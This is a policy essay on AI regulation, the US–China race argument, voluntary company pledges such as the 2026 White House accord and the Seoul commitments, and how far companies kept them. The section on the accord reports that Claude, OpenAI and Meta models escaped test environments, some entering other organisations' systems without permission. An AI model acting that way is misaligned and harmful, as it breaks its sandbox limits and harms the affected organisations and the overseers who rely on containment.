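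A regulator's speed depends on its resources as well as its rules. American drug approvals took a median of 26.6 months before a 1992 law let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. Abiri puts the more recent figure at about 9.9 months. That would still be too long for AI models, and a country that wants faster mandatory testing has to pay for the testers.

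### When developers asked for rules

In 2025 leading developers made the race argument themselves. Abiri describes a submission to the White House in which OpenAI warned that rules could drive AI development to places with less oversight and undermine national security. Google complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to the risks of AI and too little to the costs of regulating it.

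By the autumn of 2026 some AI companies had changed their position. OpenAI had asked in June for a binding national framework, and on September 9 it called again for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

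Not every company wanted this. In August, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in Rendall et al.). AP reported in December that it was unclear how much oversight the companies would accept in practice.

OpenAI's request and Amodei's affect the first premise differently. A developer that asks for mandatory testing probably expects that it can afford it, which is evidence that the rules would not slow it much. But it may also have a commercial motive, since restricting AI can unfairly benefit incumbents, as Vance said in Paris.

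Amodei, by contrast, wanted slower development, so he could accept that rules slow developers down. He disagreed with the fourth premise because he thought the added safety was worth some lost speed. He also asked for coordination, because a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. A national law could solve that problem among American companies, but not between American and Chinese ones.

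The first premise may therefore still hold for some kinds of rule, but the developers' requests make it harder for officials to claim that they are sparing the industry a burden it can't bear. Trump still chose a voluntary accord on September 29. Asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

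### Where investment goes and how long a lead lasts

Vance was right that the United States attracts far more AI investment than any other country. It received $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China, according to Abiri. These figures leave out state spending, which matters more in China, and they don't show that light regulation caused the difference. China had binding rules on generative AI that year, but it also faced American export controls on chips.

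Europe is the more common comparison. Bradford argues that Europe trails the United States mainly because of its fragmented and shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets, with regulation playing a smaller part. The UK had no frontier AI law to drive companies away, yet 43% of founders surveyed by Tech Nation, a network for British startups, said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Tech Nation pointed to shortages of specialist talent and of capital for growing companies. If founders want to leave a country without such a law, avoiding one will not be enough to keep them.

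California's experience is good evidence that a transparency law does not deter investors. The state's SB 53 has applied to OpenAI and Anthropic, both headquartered there, since January 2026. In September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, while Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion, according to Basu. SB 53 is a light law, so this is weak evidence of how investors would react to mandatory approval.

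On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Abiri concludes that leads in AI disappear within months and that giving up safety rules to extend one makes little sense.

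China probably caught up more slowly than the numbers indicate. When two models both approach the top score on a test, the gap between their scores has to shrink, even if one is still much better at harder tasks. The figures also end in early 2025, and the field moves quickly. A defender of the race argument can also use them to support the opposite conclusion. If the United States is only a few months ahead, a rule that delays it by a few months could erase its lead.

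Which conclusion is right depends on why the gap closed. Abiri points to published research, openly released models, researchers changing jobs, and cheaper training. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, said it had trained a competitive model for about $6 million, although its full development costs were probably much higher. Passing or not passing an American safety law would do little to change any of these factors. Export controls target the lead more directly, but Abiri doubts that they work well and cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign the controls had hindered innovation.

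### Whether China would bind itself

In January 2025 Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said that Biden's executive order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)" China had by then required security assessments for public generative AI services for more than a year, so the general claim that Beijing will not regulate AI is false.

The argument about racing China is stronger when it is based on what China's rules require. Its 2023 measures on generative AI mainly protect the state's control of information, including by requiring companies to follow "core socialist values". They don't make developers test whether a model could help build a weapon or escape human control. Beijing also softened the measures to encourage development. The draft would have required a licence before launch for all services, but the final text dropped this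 blanket requirement. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar who studies Chinese technology regulation, argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones.

China has also been wary of international limits. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, its representative, Wu Zhaohui, insisted that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI. Abiri reads Chinese policy papers as rejecting any framework that could contain the country's progress. This suggests that China will regulate its companies for its own purposes but is unlikely to accept limits on how capable its models may become.

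Researchers disagree about whether China is racing at all. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes at length, called the story of a US–China race for global dominance largely a "fiction". He argued that the strongest versions come almost entirely from the West, and that many of their promoters stand to gain from looser rules or more investment. He saw the actual race as mostly among companies based in the United States. Rendall and colleagues concluded more cautiously in October 2026 that China does "not yet" appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but they worried that American policy could provoke it into doing so.

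If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, a federal law would do little to weaken American companies against their main competitors, because it would bind all of them at once. His argument about China's intentions is weaker. Chinese leaders also describe AI as a contest between great powers, and a state trying to catch up quietly would have little reason to announce a race. The race story could also be true even though it benefits companies.

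Rivals can reach agreements on AI, though these have been shallow so far. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, for example. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) notes that Washington and Moscow cooperated to prevent accidental nuclear detonations despite their rivalry. Each side had reason to avoid an accident whatever the other did. Similarly, a country benefits from AI safety rules that guard against its own developers' mistakes even if its rival doesn't adopt them, so agreeing on such rules takes less trust than agreeing to limit AI capabilities.

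### Whether losing the lead is worse than the risk

The fourth premise, which officials rarely spell out, is a comparison between the harm a law would prevent and the harm of losing the lead. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm to a country, losing the lead would do 20, and a law would reduce the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The law then prevents one unit of expected harm, so it is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of losing the lead by more than five percentage points. Someone who thinks a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as the catastrophe will accept a much smaller increase.

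Defenders of the race argument point out that a national law covers only the developers it can reach. If it slows a careful company and lets a careless foreign one take the lead, it may leave the world no safer. The lead could also matter more in future than it has so far. Rendall and colleagues describe how AI systems might speed up AI research until one state gains a decisive advantage. If that happened, past evidence that rivals catch up within months would be a poor guide, and even a short delay could have serious consequences.

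The race argument is most persuasive if AI is about to become overwhelmingly powerful, but that is also when skipping safety work would be most dangerous, which strengthens the case for rules. A system powerful enough to give one country a decisive advantage would be extremely dangerous if its developer lost control of it, and this is more likely if the developer is in a hurry. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one side can win such a race, that the fear of losing could itself start a war, and that in the worst case both sides lose to the AI.

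The Trump administration has accepted some loss of speed for the sake of security. In June 2026 it restricted exports because of what Anthropic's newest models could do. This is hard to reconcile with doing "whatever it takes" to lead, and it suggests that officials object more to permanent rules than to constraints in general.

The argument that regulation would make a country lose the innovation race is strongest against laws that could delay a release for months while foreign models stay on the market. As a prediction of whether governments will legislate, it has a mixed record. It fits federal policy under Trump, but California, home to several of the leading developers, passed a safety law in 2025 after its governor vetoed a broader bill in 2024. China adopted binding rules while it was still trying to catch up.

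## Company pledges as political announcements

The race argument concerns the harm a law could do to a country. Politicians may also like pledges because announcing them brings publicity. A leader can enjoy the publicity and still worry sincerely about AI or China, so we can't learn much by guessing at motives. But if publicity were the main attraction, we would expect leaders to announce pledges when they have an audience to impress, and officials to do little about them once that audience has gone.

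### Why leaders can easily take credit for a pledge

The political scientist David Mayhew gave the standard definition of credit claiming in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974). Members of Congress claim credit when they try to make people believe that they personally caused the government to do something those people want. Mayhew assumed that members care only about re-election and concluded that they would claim credit, advertise their names, and take positions, which means publicly saying things that voters like whether or not anything follows.

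A single member of Congress can't plausibly take credit for a major law, so Mayhew expected members to prefer small benefits that people can trace to one person, such as a new federal building in their district. A president has a milder version of the same problem. To pass a law on mandatory testing, Trump would have needed at least seven Democratic senators, who would have claimed their share of the credit. When the White House negotiates a pledge, the president is the only obvious politician to credit.

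A pledge also needs no legislative vote, budget or regulator. Officials can have it ready by a fixed date because they can drop whatever the companies refuse to sign. At the announcement, a political leader appears alongside famous executives. The leader seems to have influence over a powerful industry and the executives seem responsible, so neither side has much reason to point out weaknesses in the text.

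*President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet on the June testing order, is an example of credit claiming. It calls Trump "the most forward leaning President on innovation in American history" and lists his AI policies by date, including an action plan, two executive orders and a cyber strategy, all of which he could issue without a vote in Congress.

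Mayhew was writing about government actions, whereas a pledge is a promise by companies. A leader who announces one is claiming to have changed what the companies will do. The leader has little to take credit for if the companies were already doing it, and the announcement was only position taking if they never do it. It can take years to find out whether the pledge changed anything, and by then the leader has already had the publicity.

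### What companies promised at four summits

International summits create demand for company pledges because the host needs something to announce by the closing day. Governments rarely agree on binding rules within a few months, but companies can sign a short pledge in that time. At the four main AI summits since 2023, company pledges tended to match what the host wanted to be known for.

Rishi Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Shortly beforehand, leading developers published their safety policies at his government's request. On the last day, he announced that a group of governments and companies had agreed on a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. The plan wasn't binding, and part of it wasn't new, since Sunak had said in June that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give Britain early access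 to their models. Governments followed up more firmly by commissioning an international scientific report on AI safety and arranging further summits in South Korea and France.

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron's main announcement in Paris was €109 billion of private investment in AI in France. Frontier developers made no new set of safety promises there, and another summit followed in India.

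At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, India, the host, wanted AI to be useful to developing countries. Companies promised to share anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to test them in more languages. Neither promise dealt with dangerous capabilities. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, contrasts the Bletchley Declaration, whose 28 signatories focused on safety and fair access, with the New Delhi declaration, which stressed "industry-led voluntary measures". It adds that this wording matched the Trump administration's position.

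The timing and content of the summits fit the credit-claiming explanation well. But publicity can also improve a pledge. A series of summits gives companies deadlines, and a host looking for something to announce could ask them what they had done since the last meeting. That works only if the next host cares about the same subject. Macron and the Indian government had different priorities from Sunak, so they had less reason to use their summits to check promises companies had made at earlier ones.

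### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The accord of September 29, 2026 followed months of incidents with AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed cases of models getting out of their test environments. Mascellino connects these disclosures to the accord's language about models that hack in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The day before the signing, OpenAI held back its Astra 6.1 model because the model had not met safety standards in internal tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

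Six executives signed alongside Trump. Four were chief executives: Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for that company, and Elon Musk signed for xAI. The document's full subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Each company agreed to put in place four layers of controls and audits:

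1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
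4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI developers over alleged coordination to "pace" development. This is a weakness of self-regulation, because a statute could require all the companies to follow the same standard, whereas an agreement among competitors may expose them to lawsuits.

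The accord has no penalty for companies that break it, and no official is responsible for enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and described it as "a form of protection", according to CNA's *Trump, tech executives sign 'morally binding' AI document*. He said he might form a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", but gave no names. When he spoke of "self-regulation", he added that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that", according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Those agencies can act if someone breaks an existing law, but they can't make a company keep a promise to hire an auditor.

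The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," and that they were committed to the steps whether or not a law required them. They set no date or condition for codifying anything, which makes the statement weaker than the 2023 text, where the companies expected regulation to replace their promises.

Trump asked Congress for one piece of legislation that day, which Basu reports would write the term "super intelligence" into law. He also signed an order telling federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".

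Trump posted the lunch seating chart on social media, with Huang on his right and Musk on his left. Earlier that day he had launched America.gov, an AI chatbot for government services, and vowed to "never stifle" AI. He told reporters about the accord before the White House released the text, so at first they had only his description of it. His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, which fits Mayhew's definition of credit claiming almost exactly.

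### What officials and companies did next

On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Ferguson's agency is investigating two of the signatories, but his power over them comes from the FTC Act, not the accord.

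The White House's AI task force was mainly charged with writing a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. It held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that members also commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on threats to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and loss of control over models.

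Outside auditors complained that nobody had set rules for them. The accord lets each company choose its auditor and what the auditor checks. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. Another auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argued that a credible market protects firms that do the work properly from competitors who don't. Both work in an industry that such rules would help, but their concern is reasonable. If a developer picks and pays its auditor and no one defines a competent audit, a firm that asks fewer questions can charge less and is more appealing to hire.

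On December 3 officials met representatives of all six companies and set dates for each of the four layers. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding", and the new dates don't change that. The first deadline has not yet passed, and the White House has announced no consequence for missing one.

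### Telling a serious pledge from an announcement

A government that wants a pledge to change what companies do has reason to include terms that make failure visible. Three are easy to look for: a deadline, which lets anyone see that a company is late; a checker from outside the company, named in the pledge so that the company can't pick a lenient one; and a public report, which lets people outside the agreement judge the result. A government that wants only an announcement has reason to leave such terms out, because a missed deadline or a critical report brings bad publicity later.

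| Pledge | Deadline | Named checker | Public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | None | None; companies chose their own outside testers | Yes, on significant new models |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes, the Paris summit in February 2025 | None | Yes, the safety frameworks themselves |
| White House accord as signed, September 2026 | None | An auditor, but each company chooses its own | None; auditors report to the board committee |
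| White House accord after the December 2026 meeting | Yes, December 31 and January 31 | Still each company's choice | A public process for controls, but no promise to publish audits |

By this count, the Seoul commitments were the most serious of the three pledges and the accord as signed was the least serious. The December meeting improved the accord, mostly by adding dates.

A simple count can mislead, though. A company can publish a vague safety framework on time, whereas a good auditor with access to its systems could find problems that no published document would reveal. External auditing is the accord's main advance on the earlier pledges. Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework" and thought it better than companies assessing only their own work. His description fits the standards meetings better than the audits, because the third layer requires an independent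 auditor rather than a rival company. A company can meet the December 31 deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the audit itself takes another year.

None of these signs shows a government's motives. Officials may leave out a checker because they are in a hurry or because no qualified body exists, as probably happened in 2023. The absence of all three is a better warning, especially if officials add nothing in the following months. By that measure, the 2023 commitments did badly after Apple joined, and the 2026 accord has done somewhat better so far.

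### Whether voters give credit for pledges

A politician who claims credit for something assumes that voters like it. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". AP also reported that the public overwhelmingly wants the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Trump's message on the day of the accord was close to the opposite. He promised not to slow the technology and said that companies would police themselves.

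Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in the elections five weeks later. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. At the September event, Trump had said that AI companies would help pay for schools and teachers in towns that hosted data centres, and that "data centers are going to be very popular". Mayhew thought politicians could most easily claim credit for local, visible benefits like these, but the promise doesn't seem to have persuaded many of those voters.

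This evidence is suggestive at best. The law firm doesn't name the pollster, and the exit poll combined AI with data centres, so many respondents may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than rogue agents. Opponents had probably started organising the ballot measures long before Trump made his offer. The AP-NORC survey took place in the month of the accord, so most respondents could not have been reacting to it. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may also be satisfied with a voluntary audit, or may not know that it is voluntary. A president's party often loses seats in a midterm election whatever it does about AI.

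The polls make it hard to argue that pledges win many votes, but politicians might still expect them to, or might care about other audiences. AP reports that Trump views the AI industry as an engine of the stock market. Investors may have liked an accord that promised safety without slowing anyone down. Some voters approved of his general approach, but his attempt to rebrand AI had little success. In a poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 53% preferred the term "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

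Avoiding blame may explain the accord better than claiming credit. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually try harder to escape blame than to win credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. When the public fears AI, a government risks far more blame than it can hope to win in credit. The accord's starting principle is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". If an agent causes a disaster next year, Trump can point out that the companies accepted responsibility in writing. That defence would be weaker if his own agencies had tested and approved the model, so on this view, leaving out a government checker protects the president as well as the companies.

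### A real first step?

Officials and some signatories describe pledges as the beginning of a process. Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, said the point was "getting the process started", according to Roll Call. He suggested that officials could bring the industry together, learn which rules companies thought they could work under, and perhaps end up with a certification scheme like the international standards for quality management. He also hoped this work would inform state legislatures.

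The argument that pledges can make legislation easier has some merit. Writing an audit rule is easier after several companies have hired auditors and learned what auditors can check. Crowell & Moring notes that the FRONTIER Act in the House already includes many of the accord's principles, such as internal risk management and independent evaluation, so Congress could turn much of the accord into law without starting from scratch. It would also be harder to convince lawmakers that audits are impossible once six leading companies had arranged them.

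Other evidence suggests that pledges are more than publicity. Nolan reported that the White House kept secret the framework that came out of its August meeting with AI companies. A government that only wanted credit would have published something, so the administration must have had other reasons for working with the companies, such as the security risks that alarmed officials in April. The December meeting is further evidence, because it took place a month after the midterms, too late for the accord to win Trump votes in them. Officials did use the meeting to reassure people, however, by repeating the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

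The administration may also have set the dates because Democrats, who planned to make audits mandatory, were about to take over Congress. A voluntary scheme that is visibly working gives Republicans a reason to vote against a compulsory one. The dates were useful to Trump under either explanation, so we can infer little from them about whether he sees the accord as a step towards a law.

His officials could easily make the argument that the pledges are a first step more convincing. In early January they could publish a list of which of the six companies had hired an auditor, and whom. In February they could do the same for the board committees, and then say what an audit would have to find before they asked Congress for a law.

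## The Seoul commitments and firms beyond a government's jurisdiction

A summit host may also want pledges because the companies it worries about are abroad. Twenty companies have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korea announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Eleven are headquartered in the United States, three in China, two each in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each in Canada and France. Ministers from 27 countries signed a statement at the same summit, and 22 of those countries are home to none of the 20 companies. The UK is one of the 22, because Google DeepMind works mainly from London but belongs to an American company.

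A government can pass a law to regulate AI developers based abroad, but the law binds only those that do business in its country. It can seek a treaty, but other states then have to agree on a text, ratify it and let someone verify that they comply. It can also ask the companies for voluntary commitments, which doesn't require any other state's consent. The case for these commitments is that only they can work soon enough. This assumes that foreign companies will sign, that they will keep their word when nobody can force them to, and that laws and treaties are as ineffective as they appear.

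### When governments prefer informal agreements

In *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), the political scientist Charles Lipson gave four reasons why states avoid treaties. They may want to avoid a formal and visible commitment, avoid ratification at home, or be able to renegotiate easily as circumstances change, or they may be in a hurry. Informal agreements are less reliable, because breaking a treaty does more political damage.

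Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), compared agreements by how strongly they bind the parties, how precise they are, and whether the parties let an outside body interpret or enforce them. They expected states to choose softer agreements when a subject is uncertain, when rules would intrude on sovereignty, or when the parties want different things. They expected states to want binding law when cooperation is valuable but cheating is tempting and would harm the others.

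Frontier AI fits both descriptions. Nobody knows what the next models will do, and governments see AI as a matter of national security, so a treaty would be hard to write. But a developer that halts a dangerous model loses ground to its rivals, so developers have a strong temptation to cheat. On this theory, informal promises work well for cheap steps that anyone can observe, such as publishing a document, but poorly for expensive steps taken in private, such as stopping a training run. The Seoul commitments contain both kinds of promise.

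The table compares them with a treaty and with the G7's code of conduct, an earlier attempt to influence developers in many countries.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | G7 code of conduct, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | States | The G7 governments, on behalf of nobody but themselves | Companies |
| Obligation | Binding on states, which must pass laws for their own industries | Guidance that companies may follow | A public promise |
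| Precision | Lists of chemicals and deadlines for destroying them | General actions | Each company sets its own thresholds |
| Who checks | International inspectors | Companies report on themselves | Whoever reads what the companies publish |
| Speed | Open for signature in 1993, in force in 1997 | Immediate | Immediate, with about nine months to publish a framework |

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, issued its code in October 2023 as part of the Hiroshima Process. It lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI anywhere, including testing models before and after release, protecting them from theft, and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Companies do not have to sign the code, and it sets no deadline or point at which a company must stop. Since 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has run a voluntary scheme in which companies describe how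 they follow the code.

In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, world leaders promised to keep supporting the G7 code but only noted the new company commitments. Unlike the code, however, the commitments name the companies that agreed to follow them and set a deadline.

Governments have also written a binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets each state decide how to apply it to private companies. It does not require developers to test for dangerous capabilities.

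### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies signed on May 21, 2024. The text, which the policy archive AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, sets out eight numbered promises under three outcomes:

1. Companies manage risks effectively. They assess risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. They set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how they will keep risks below them, and say what they will do if a model reaches one.
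2. Companies are accountable. They assign roles, responsibilities and resources for keeping the promises, and review their internal governance.
3. Companies are open with outsiders. They publish how they are carrying out the promises and explain what part governments, researchers and the public play in assessing risk.

The strongest promise, in the fourth paragraph, is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if a company cannot keep risks below its thresholds. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit of February 2025.

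The signatories also affirmed eight existing good practices, from red-teaming to research on society's greatest challenges. These match the eight White House commitments of 2023 almost item by item, so companies in South Korea, the UAE, France and China accepted nearly the same list that American officials had negotiated mainly with American companies.

Companies kept a lot of discretion. They choose their own thresholds, with input from "home governments as appropriate", meaning the government of the country where each company is headquartered. They can withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Their approaches to all eight promises "may evolve", provided they explain the changes publicly. The commitments also cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company behind the leaders can argue that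 its models fall outside them.

The definition of home governments matters to a country like the UK. The Seoul text suggests that companies consider tests by independent evaluators, their home governments and bodies those governments approve, but it gives no other government a right to test. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore have agreed to Washington's reported request to delay the UK AISI's access in September 2026 without breaking their Seoul commitments.

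Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four developers which had promised the UK at Bletchley to open their models for pre-release testing had not yet done so. The magazine asked the UK's technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

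In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' promise to halt dangerous models but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" be needed alongside it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

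### Chinese and Gulf companies

China is the clearest case of a government staying out while a company based there made a pledge. Zhipu, a Beijing developer now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul company commitments. Chinese officials attended the summit in person, but China did not sign the leaders' declaration and is not listed among the signatories to the ministers' statement in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. It had signed the Bletchley Declaration and later signed the Paris statement, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes.

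On February 7, 2025, days before the Paris summit, the UK added four companies to the list in its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to MLex (2025), they were the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

The UAE is a weaker example. Two Emirati organisations, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, signed on the first day of the summit. The UAE did not join the leaders' declaration that day, which only ten countries and the EU joined, but it signed the ministers' statement the next day. The Technology Innovation Institute is a public research body in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE's national security adviser chairs G42, so their signatures probably had official approval.

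Beijing may not have objected to Zhipu's signature. A Chinese developer needs the authorities' permission to offer its services, so it would be unlikely to sign something they opposed. A company can make a pledge when its government is reluctant to sign an international statement, but probably not when the government objects outright to the pledge.

The Seoul text may also have influenced companies that never signed it. In late 2024 a Chinese industry alliance published its own AI Safety Commitments, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, pointed out their distinctive similarities to the Seoul text. The first signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance's cloud company Volcano Engine and a Beijing company listed as "DeepQuest", according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. "DeepQuest" is probably DeepSeek, since it is a literal translation of DeepSeek's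 Chinese name. None of these four is on the Seoul list. Both groups could have drawn on the same earlier work, so the resemblance doesn't prove influence, but it shows that Chinese companies were willing to make similar promises at home.

### Who published a safety framework

In September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit, only four companies had published a safety framework, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). By March 2025, twelve had, according to METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests frontier models and helped develop the idea of these frameworks. Wildeford reports that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 published theirs around the time of the Paris summit. Some might have written one anyway, but the timing is good evidence that the deadline mattered.

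METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), published in December, lists the same twelve companies as the March count. All twelve are Seoul signatories, so the other eight signatories had missed the deadline by at least ten months.

| Home country | Published a framework | No framework on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection |
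| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| UAE | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | None |
| France | None | Mistral |

Among the eight, IBM published a summary of its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Inflection had lost two of its three founders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the summit, so it may have had no frontier models to write about. Yet Reid Hoffman, the third founder, had ended the company's statement in the official announcement by looking forward to "discussing our safety framework" in France.

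Compliance by country gives mixed support to the argument for pledges. Nine of the eleven American developers, the foreign companies that matter most to London or Seoul, did what they promised. Only three of the nine signatories from other countries did. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found. The pledge worked worst on companies whose governments had least to do with it, and these are also the companies that Western governments would find hardest to reach by law.

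The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 3, found that Zhipu still had no published framework and urged Mistral to publish one. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, but anyone can easily check whether a company has published a framework.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can publish a framework that promises very little. Within days of the Paris summit, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, reported that most of the original signatories had not met every part of the pledge. Its examples included Meta and xAI, which had both published documents, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). xAI's document was still a draft.

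The most detailed assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so the companies could do much better without inventing anything new.

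Several of the gaps concern provisions of the Seoul text, including that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and that many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including pausing development. Seven of the twelve earned no credit on internal audit.

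The scores need careful interpretation because AI risk management is new, and any young industry would score poorly against a standard built on decades of experience in nuclear power. The researchers scored what companies had written, so a careful company with a short document would do poorly. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, also helped to write one of the documents it scored. Its founder, Campos (2025), who co-wrote the study, said in *The EU Code of Practice* that SaferAI had co-written G42's framework.

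By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks in December 2025 set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did both. So six of the 20 signatories had written down both parts of the promise not to develop or deploy, the strongest they made in Seoul.

The Future of Life Institute reports that four of those six companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Some of these changes may date from before METR's count. Members of the institute's review panel said that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". As Abbott and Snidal's theory would predict, most companies kept the easy, visible promise to publish, while the harder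 promise to stop began to weaken as competition intensified.

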